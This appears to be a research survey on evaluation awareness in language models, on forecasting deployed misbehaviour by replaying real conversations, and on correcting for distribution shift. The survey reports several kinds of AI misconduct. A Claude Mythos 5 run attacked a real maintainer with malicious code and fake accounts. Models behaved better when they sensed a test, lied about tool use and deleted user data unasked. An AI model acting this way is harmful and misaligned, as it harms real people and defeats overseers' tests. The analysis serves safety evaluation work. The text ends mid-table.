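Suppose a tester leaves a file of passwords where an AI agent will find it, and the agent doesn't open it. If someone later shows the agent the transcript and asks whether it came from a test, the agent may correctly identify it as one. The agent may also have written "this looks like a test" without being prompted, in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Neither shows that the agent would have opened the file in real use, and the test result is misleading only if it would have.

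Recognising a test, mentioning it and behaving differently because of it can occur in any combination. A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish evaluation from deployment at some of their layers. A model may also mention the test and then do what it would have done anyway.

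### Measurements on GPT-5.2

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports three measurements of GPT-5.2. In the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and judged whether each came from real use or an evaluation. In the second, a monitor searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as intended. In the third, another monitor looked for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario.

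The replayed conversations in the table are real ones in which GPT-5.2 wrote the last reply afresh.

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
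| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The near-perfect figures in the first column are less remarkable than they look because, judging by its reasoning, the detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms came from real users who were testing the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. The detector also had an easier job than a model doing a task, because it saw the whole transcript and was asked a direct question.

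A 5% false alarm rate is high when tests are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, only about 2% of the conversations the detector flagged would be tests. A model that relied on the same cues would therefore treat many ordinary users as testers.

Almost all of the mentions behind the 26.80% figure come from one test, "sabotage safety eval". It supplied about 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 scheming transcripts, and GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 43.68% of those 6,000. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test, yet the detector classified only one transcript from those eight as real use. An evaluator who counted mentions would have concluded that these eight tests were realistic.

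Metagaming includes more than a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In a reward-hacking test with a time constraint, GPT-5.2 considered how its work would be assessed in 97.86% of transcripts, much as a programmer would in a timed exam. On SWE-Bench, it reasoned about oversight in 29% of transcripts without ever mentioning an alignment test.

Williams and colleagues also had monitors rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming affected the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests, 0.25 on AIME and 0.08 in real conversations. It was about 630 times as high in scheming tests as in real conversations, mostly because metagaming was about 520 times as common. Each rating is one language model's judgment of another's written reasoning. The ratings give reason to suspect that the cues changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, but nobody removed the cues to check.

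### Newer models

Signs of awareness of being tested have increased since GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of them than GPT-6 Astra, while the two performed similarly on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. That is plausible, but the scores would also be similar if awareness did not affect them.

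On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

If a model mentions being evaluated less often, that is not necessarily an improvement. In real ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 said it was being evaluated in 10.3 of every 100,000 responses, compared with 2.2 of every 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or it may have suspected them as often but written about it less. OpenAI has warned that metagaming may not stay visible in the chain of thought.

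### When a model takes real people for part of the test

The most detailed evidence on behaviour comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it described the people it targeted as "personas", submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

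Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, asked whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

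After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the investigators also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

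What a model says about its situation can therefore be a poor guide to how it acts. The investigators also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such files too. All 15 kinds favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which looks more like making excuses than honest confusion.

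Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in these experiments. After reading the transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think that part of the improvement may come from the model more often suspecting that its alignment is being tested, which generally leads models not to attack. More recent Anthropic models also showed more of this suspicion in a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

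These two suspicions seem to push a model's behavior in opposite directions. Suspecting that the people in a test are not real gives the model an excuse to attack, while suspecting that somebody is checking whether it will attack gives it a reason to hold back. A single rate of evaluation awareness combines the two, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a test makes a model look better or worse than it is.

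It would be a mistake to discount bad behaviour because the model said it was in a simulation, since Mythos 5 also concluded that real people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results, so its conduct in this situation is unknown.

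### How choosing the best scorer can favour dependence on cues

Suppose a model behaves well in a share *U* of cases with no signs of a test, and such signs raise this share by *T*. The selection argument then has four steps.

1. Every case in the reference data has signs of a test, so the reference score is *R* = *U* + *T*.
2. In real use, only a fraction *f* of cases look like tests, so true quality is *D* = *U* + *fT*.
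3. The candidate's bias is the difference, *b* = (1 − *f*)*T*. The more its good conduct depends on cues, the more the test overrates it.
4. A developer who picks the highest *R* is picking for *U* and *T* together, and can't see how much of each the winner has.

Suppose one candidate behaves well 97% of the time everywhere, and another does so 99.5% of the time in tests but 90% of the time when nothing suggests a test. If 5% of real conversations look like tests, the second candidate behaves well in 0.05 × 99.5 + 0.95 × 90 = 90.5% of real conversations. It scores 2.5 points higher than the first in the test but 6.5 points lower in real use.

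With more candidates, the result depends on how *U* and *T* vary. If they are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of three points, the winner among ten candidates will score about 6.5 points above average on the test. Its real conduct will be only about 3.4 points above average, because half of the gain in score comes from *T*. The developer still gets a better model than a random choice would give, but also one whose good conduct depends more on cues.

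This doesn't happen in every pool. In the simple model used earlier for large pools, selection raises *T* only when

variance of *T* + covariance of *U* and *T* > 0

The covariance can be strongly negative if models that behave well everywhere have little room to do better in tests. If three candidates have *U* values of 60, 80 and 99 and *T* values of 20, 10 and 0, their test scores are 80, 90 and 99, and the model with the highest score doesn't depend on cues at all. The argument is therefore strongest when the candidates differ more in how they respond to tests than in how they behave otherwise.

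Training exerts the same pressure as selection. If every training scenario looks like a test, a model that behaves well everywhere earns the same reward as one that behaves well only when it sees signs of a test. The reward therefore gives the second model no incentive to behave well in real use.

Reweighting can't fix this. In the customer-service example, short questions made up 20% of the reference data, so an evaluator could give each one more weight. Here, the reference data contain almost no cases that could pass for real use. Among GPT-5.2's roughly 10,000 scheming transcripts, the detector mistook only one for real use, which is too few for a sensible estimate. Two candidates that behave differently only when there are no cues would produce identical reference data, so any set of weights would give them identical scores.

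Developers and buyers already face choices like this. In an earlier round of UK AISI tests of whether a model would continue sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Opus 4.7 had the best result and may well be the right choice, but AISI advises caution because models increasingly recognise evaluations and the tests cover a limited range of misbehaviour.

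### Whether recognition changes anything

All of this assumes that *T* is large for at least some candidates, which there are good reasons to doubt. GPT-5.2's detector recognised nearly every AIME problem as a test, but recognising a test does not change the correct answer to a mathematics problem. In three of the scheming tests, the monitors found no metagaming and no mentions of a test, so if recognition influenced the model there, it did not show in what the model wrote. Evidence that a target was real did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked.

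The Mythos 5 result is the best of these, because the investigators changed what the model knew and watched what it did. But they changed its information about the target, not the signs that somebody was testing its alignment, and suspecting an alignment test seems to produce good conduct. The model was also still in a simulation, and may have noticed that it was.

The evidence on the other side is no stronger. Opus 5.5 suspects more often that it is being tested and attacks less often, but training the model to be careful could cause both. A model that has learned to consider consequences will probably also notice more often that a scenario is odd.

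An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model the same task and the same temptation with and without the signs of a test. The rate of bad behaviour will rise without the signs if good conduct depends on them, and will stay the same if recognition changes nothing. The experimenters would have to confirm with a detector that the second version passes for real use, because otherwise equal rates could just mean that some signs were still there. They would also need about 1,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%.

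Instead of trying to write a perfectly realistic scenario, researchers using open-weight models could suppress the model's internal distinction between evaluation and deployment and see whether its behavior changes. However, suppressing part of a network may also have other effects.

Either experiment would estimate *T* for one model. Testing the claim about selection requires estimating *T* for many candidates and checking whether those with the best test scores also have the largest *T*. No one has published such a comparison for the models discussed here. Until someone does, a developer choosing between two models with near-perfect safety scores would learn more from how each behaves in cases without cues than from a small difference between the scores.

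## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method that replays real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The developer can check the forecast after release. Real conversations are an obvious source of cases without signs of a test, and GPT-5.2 judged OpenAI's replays to be tests about as rarely as it judged real use to be.

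### How the replay works

The procedure that Williams and colleagues describe runs as follows:

1. Draw messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known kinds.
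5. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, have a language model grade the replies, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
6. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form. The replay might keep the conversation through the second question, then have GPT-5.4 answer that question. The replay can't show how the user would have responded to GPT-5.4. In early experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

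Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about the use of tools. Because most of these are rare, they measured errors as ratios:

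error = larger of the two rates / smaller of the two rates

If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI reports that the median error across the GPT-5 series was also a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were roughly ten times worse.

### Predicting the direction of change

One baseline was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts. It consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, and covers nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all the tracked kinds of misbehaviour, the replay was right about the direction of changes this large 84% of the time.

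The case-by-case results that Williams and colleagues publish make the replay's advantage look smaller. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were ties, because no model wrote extremist content in response to them. These ties are a real weakness, since the rate of extremist content in actual use changed by a factor of 2.5 or more each time. Excluding extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. The remaining difference comes entirely from violent wrongdoing, where results from the challenging prompts had the wrong direction of change twice. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine.

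### Predicting the rate

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. A forecast can achieve a high correlation without predicting any change between models, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about 100 times as common as others and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's real rates.

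The second baseline reused the old rates, which amounts to forecasting no change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast for GPT-5.4 by the probability it gave to the number of failures they later observed. The replay did better than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). It did better than rates estimated from the challenging prompts for six of nine kinds, and its average score was also better (*p* = 0.047).

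The second result is weaker evidence than its *p*-value suggests. The team registered a first forecast on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release, and a revised one on April 20, after improving the replay but before anyone had looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two baseline errors that had both favoured the replay, so they do not treat the final comparison as confirmatory. The March forecast, the only one made entirely before release, did not clearly beat the challenging prompts (*p* = 0.13) or the assumption of no change (*p* = 0.64).

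The table shows some of the individual forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

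Lying about tools became three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. This behaviour was 21 times as common as forecast.

Harassment shows why the assumption of no change was hard to beat. The real rate changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the replay estimates, 37.6 and 36.5, were both well below it. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change by comparing one replay with another, which largely cancelled out shared biases like this one.

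Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay came closer to the real rate than the assumption of no change for eight of 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Where it changed less, the replay came closer for only three of nine. But this split disadvantages the assumption of no change, because the first group contains the cases where that assumption was most wrong. A developer can't know before release which cases those will be.

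### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

A replay can reveal new kinds of failure, whereas challenging prompts test for those a developer already knows about. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT during the period. They later ran their automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and concluded that it would have revealed the problem before release. The old conversations did not have to contain the behaviour, because GPT-5.1 wrote new replies to them.

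The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that none occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies. That conclusion depends on the audit detecting every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. Among new behaviours, they have tested the audit's sensitivity only on calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

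### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own conversations with it. This gave them three rates for the same model:

- *A*, from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4, which is the original forecast
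- *B*, from replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4
- *C*, GPT-5.4's real rate

The error in the forecast is then the product of two ratios:

*A*/*C* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*C*)

*A* and *B* share a model and a replay environment, so *A*/*B* measures the mismatch in the conversations. *B* and *C* share a model and a population of conversations, so *B*/*C* measures the mismatch in the environment. These mismatches can cancel out. If the old conversations halve the rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

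The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate the replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to the difference because it depends on how the model uses a tool.

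This is encouraging for OpenAI, because engineers can improve an environment but can't collect users' future questions in advance. However, the comparison covers a single step between two similar models, so it doesn't show that the conversations would match as well if the new model attracted different requests, as in Li's example of the two email assistants.

Traffic also changes while the same model is in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed its system prompts and other settings during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of this variation. Williams and colleagues still suggest using the most recent conversations instead of a sample from several months.

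### Simulated tools

Tools make it much harder to build a realistic environment. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files, networks and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

OpenAI therefore has another language model write the results of the tool calls. This simulator has four sources of information:

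- the original conversation, so that an identical call can get an identical result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 did the replays. A second copy of GPT-5.4, the discriminator, received the start of a task and both the real and simulated endings in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four sources, and 49.5% when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

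GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the discriminator, so it may have missed oddities in its own text. The team also revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to make its output more convincing, although they strengthened the discriminator between rounds. More importantly, a replay can look realistic without giving the right rate of misbehaviour. A better check is to replay GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, the resulting rates matched the real ones just about within the margins of error.

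### Use in later releases

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol with a replay of GPT-5.5 on the same conversations, so that biases in the environment affect both. For disallowed content, the method predicted only two clear changes: a rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall in harmful responses about mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. Among kinds of misbehaviour that had not changed, the statistical test would still flag about one in ten as a clear change.

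Replays of GPT-5.5 with its own conversations had a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the replay method too much. A developer that keeps improving its method would have to keep the old version running to check its old forecasts.

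OpenAI roughly checked one later forecast against real use. Replays of its staff's coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's use inside the company.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. After removing every task in which either model showed such awareness, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely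 explanation for the difference, but Astra may have suspected a test in some of the remaining tasks without writing it down.

A discriminator based on GPT-5.6 Sol picked Astra's simulated ending over the real one 42.6% of the time. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing, but the discriminator could still tell it apart from real work more often than by chance.

### Public conversations as a substitute

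WildChat is a convenient substitute for ChatGPT's private conversations for outside researchers, but it is old. Its users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI could measure how much using WildChat reduces accuracy because it also knew the real rates.

The results are reported in the main paper by Williams and colleagues and in a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). The post covers more models, so its figures differ from the paper's.

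| | Main paper | Companion post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
| Error with WildChat compared with private data | 2.44 against 1.75 | 1.86 times as large |
| Ranking of models | Right for 63.9% of pairs | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |
| Error for misaligned behaviour, grader sees the reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Error for misaligned behaviour, grader sees no reasoning | 3.1 | 4.0 |

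An average error of a factor of 2.44 is small enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but too large to detect a 50% increase. In the companion post, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. When a researcher uses WildChat to decide which of two models misbehaves less in a particular way, 63.9% accuracy is only a little better than guessing.

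The last two rows of the table matter to outsiders because companies usually don't release their models' full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error only modestly. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty grew roughly threefold, probably because the reasoning is often the only place where a model's uncertainty appears.

WildChat was much less accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background. They report that the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That ratio can't be on the same scale as the averages in the table, because the six make up most of the eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in the post, and the average error for those eight was only 3.6. The ratio is therefore better evidence of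 a large difference than of its exact size. A separate statistical measure in the post also shows significantly larger errors for the six.

The likely reason is poor coverage. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Few of the sampled conversations would lead a model to use tools or work through a long task. One encouraging exception was that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use.

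### The agreement with Petri

Researchers can also use a public dataset to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts. They then asked GPT-5.4 whether each answer contained any misaligned behaviour, without giving it a list of behaviours to look for.

The researchers compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an automated audit developed by Anthropic. Petri uses synthetic multi-turn conversations to look for serious misconduct, such as deception or undermining human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order (a rank correlation of 0.973). The agreement is surprising because ordinary old chats and artificial high-stakes scenarios have little in common.

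Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. One is that behaviour in ordinary chats reflects a general tendency towards safety that also shows in high-stakes situations. If so, inexpensive public data could reveal something about dangers that hardly ever appear in the data. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends largely on ordinary failures, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. The two rankings would then agree because both measure a model's general quality, and they would provide little evidence about rare, serious misconduct.

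They do not know which explanation is right. Ranking the models only by Petri's most serious findings would help show which, because the agreement should weaken if ordinary failures cause it. Both sets of scores also followed similar trends over time, so the models' release dates alone might explain much of the agreement.

The comparison has weaknesses too. Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri scores from a published chart and had to infer some of the models' names from their release dates. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also from OpenAI, so this does little to rule out that bias.

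### What a replay can't forecast

Old conversations contain only the requests that people made to old models. If a new model is the first that can manage a user's bank account, no prefix will contain a request to do so. The forecast is therefore least informative about a release that changes what people do with the product.

Replaying conversations is also likely to miss very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Developers could replay more of the risky conversations and correct for the skewed sample, but they still need tests that deliberately provoke such failures.

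The graders can also be wrong, and an accurate forecast wouldn't reveal it. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools both in the replay and after release, the two measured rates can match while both are half the true rate. False alarms are a problem for rare behaviours, as they were for the detector of tests. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags another 10, half of the flags are false. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours and that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise. Many of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing in future models.

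Nearly all the evidence about this method comes from OpenAI, which holds both the conversations and the real rates. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to test how well public data predict their own models' behaviour, partly because WildChat came from ChatGPT users and may suit OpenAI's models best. No other laboratory appears to have published such a test or a replication of the main study. Outside researchers can repeat the WildChat replays, but only a company with its own traffic can check the forecasts against what its users later experience.

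## Detecting a mismatch and correcting for it

A company with real traffic can compare that traffic with its reference data before anyone labels any answers. The comparison takes little work, but it can't show by itself whether a difference matters.

### What unlabelled cases can reveal

The simplest way to detect a mismatch is to compare counts from the reference data and from real use. According to *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, evaluators can compare topics and question length without any annotation. They only have to match each question to a page to compare which source pages the questions need and how many questions have no source. In the Warsaw study, counts like these would have exposed the missing calendar questions before launch.

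Jensen–Shannon divergence turns a difference in shares into one number. If *M* is the average of the two distributions, then

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)

where KL is the KL divergence used earlier to measure how far training moves a policy. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. In the customer-service example, where short questions make up 20% of the reference data and 80% of real use, it is 0.28.

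This number ignores any order among the categories. For an ordered quantity such as difficulty, Sun and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance questions would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. A benchmark with too many easy questions is therefore further from a target of very hard questions than from one of moderately hard ones.

A classifier trained to tell reference cases from real ones can find differences that nobody thought to count. If both sets came from the same population, it could do no better than chance on cases kept out of its training. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of Korean web-browsing questions, compares 100 synthetic questions with 300 verified ones in this way. Given one question of each kind, the classifier would rate the synthetic one as more likely to be synthetic about 89% of the time. Much of the difference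 came from longer questions and a different mix of categories.

Simulated users are even easier to identify. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simple linear classifier distinguished real users from each of 20 simulators with about 95% accuracy or more. OpenAI's discriminator was the same kind of test, but it used a language model as the classifier and tried to pick out simulated tool results.

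### Harmless differences and invisible ones

A classifier might separate two sets of questions perfectly because one set ends every sentence with a full stop. This difference would matter only if full stops affected the answers. Similarly, the divergence of 0.28 does not distort the score of a candidate that handles short and long questions equally well.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should raise an alarm only when errors have increased significantly, and ignore benign changes. This requires some true labels, although they can arrive late. *Failing Loudly* (2018) suggests labeling only the cases that a classifier most confidently assigns to the new population rather than the reference data, and checking whether the system gets them wrong. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but it selects the cases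 least like the reference data, so their error rate doesn't estimate the rate for all users.

The opposite problem is harder to deal with, because a serious change can leave the inputs unchanged. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests this with models that make predictions from tables of data. The researchers swapped the labels in the test data but not the inputs. Accuracy collapsed, while the detector, which had no access to labels, did no better than when nothing had changed. Its apparent success on one dataset occurred only because the relabelling had slightly altered which cases the researchers sampled.

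*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy on unlabelled new data without an assumption about how the data changed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that extra unlabelled cases describe the new inputs more precisely but can't show which labels go with them. When the company in the earlier example cut its refund time from 30 days to 14, customers may have kept asking the same question in the same words, so even a million of those questions would not show that the old answer was now wrong.

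### Importance weighting

If the inputs are all that changed, the evaluator can correct the score. Let *s*(*x*) be a candidate's average score on cases of kind *x*. Its score in real use adds up *s*(*x*) over all kinds of case, each multiplied by its share of real traffic. Multiplying and dividing by *Q*(*x*) gives:

average under P = Σ *P*(*x*) *s*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) · [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] · *s*(*x*)

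The right-hand side is an average over the reference data in which each case has the weight

*w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

This is the weighting that Shimodaira proposed for training. In the customer-service example, a short question gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a long one gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With 1,000 reference questions, of which 200 are short, the corrected scores are:

- A: (200 × 4 × 0.50 + 800 × 0.25 × 0.95) / 1,000 = 59%
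- B: (200 × 4 × 0.65 + 800 × 0.25 × 0.85) / 1,000 = 69%

These are the true scores, in the right order, and nobody had to label a new answer. The cost is a loss of precision, because 200 short questions now supply 80% of the result. Effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (200 × 16 + 800 × 0.0625), or about 308, so the weighted score is about as precise as a plain average over 308 real questions. For candidate A, the standard error is about 2.8 points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 real questions.

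The formula also shows which questions to collect next. Another 100 short questions would raise the effective sample size from 308 to 458, while another 100 long ones would leave it at 308.

Real questions rarely fall into two groups, so evaluators often get the weights from the classifier described above. If it is trained on equal numbers of reference and real cases and gives a case a probability *c* of being real, that case's weight is *w* = *c*/(1 − *c*). A short question has a *c* of 0.8, which again gives a weight of 4.

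Weighting helps less when the classifier can more easily tell the reference data from real use. If short questions made up 5% of the reference data and 95% of real use, a classifier could be right 95% of the time, and after weighting, 1,000 reference questions would count as only about 55. If the shares were 1% and 99%, they would count as about ten.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines these weights with a method that needs fewer trusted labels. The evaluator labels a random sample of the benchmark and collects cheap signals, such as a judge's scores, for every question. If the labelled questions in a group happen to have higher judge scores than the group as a whole, the method adjusts for the difference. It uses the judge only for this adjustment, so a judge that consistently scores too high doesn't inflate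 the result. Across eight benchmarks, the method was between 2.7 and 11 times as efficient as using the labels alone. Those tests covered only scores for separate groups of questions. The paper gives a formula and theory for the deployment-weighted average, but no experiment.

### Two conditions for reweighting

Weighting works only if every kind of real case appears in the reference data. If customers also send photographs of receipts and the reference data contain none, there are no examples of them to give more weight to.

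The labels must also mean the same thing in both places, so that a given kind of case has the same chance of success. Suppose staff and customers both write short questions, but A correctly answers 50% of the staff's and only 40% of the customers'. Weighting still gives 59%, but the true figure is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 95 = 51%.

A high effective sample size doesn't show that either condition holds, because it depends only on the cases in the reference data. If all 1,000 reference questions were long, they would get the same weight, the effective sample size would be 1,000, and Candidate A's estimated accuracy would be 95%.

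### Reweighting old answers

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports a similar result from reweighting answers instead of questions. The study used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies, each a combination of a model and its instructions. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with standard instructions. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately confusing, unhelpful answers.

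Landesberg and Narayan wanted to know whether they could use logs of the base policy's answers to estimate how good the other policies were. They weighted each logged answer by the probability that the policy being judged would write it, divided by the probability that the base policy would. The raw weights were extremely uneven, so the researchers smoothed them.

| New policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, smoothed weights | Logged answers typical of the new policy |
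|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
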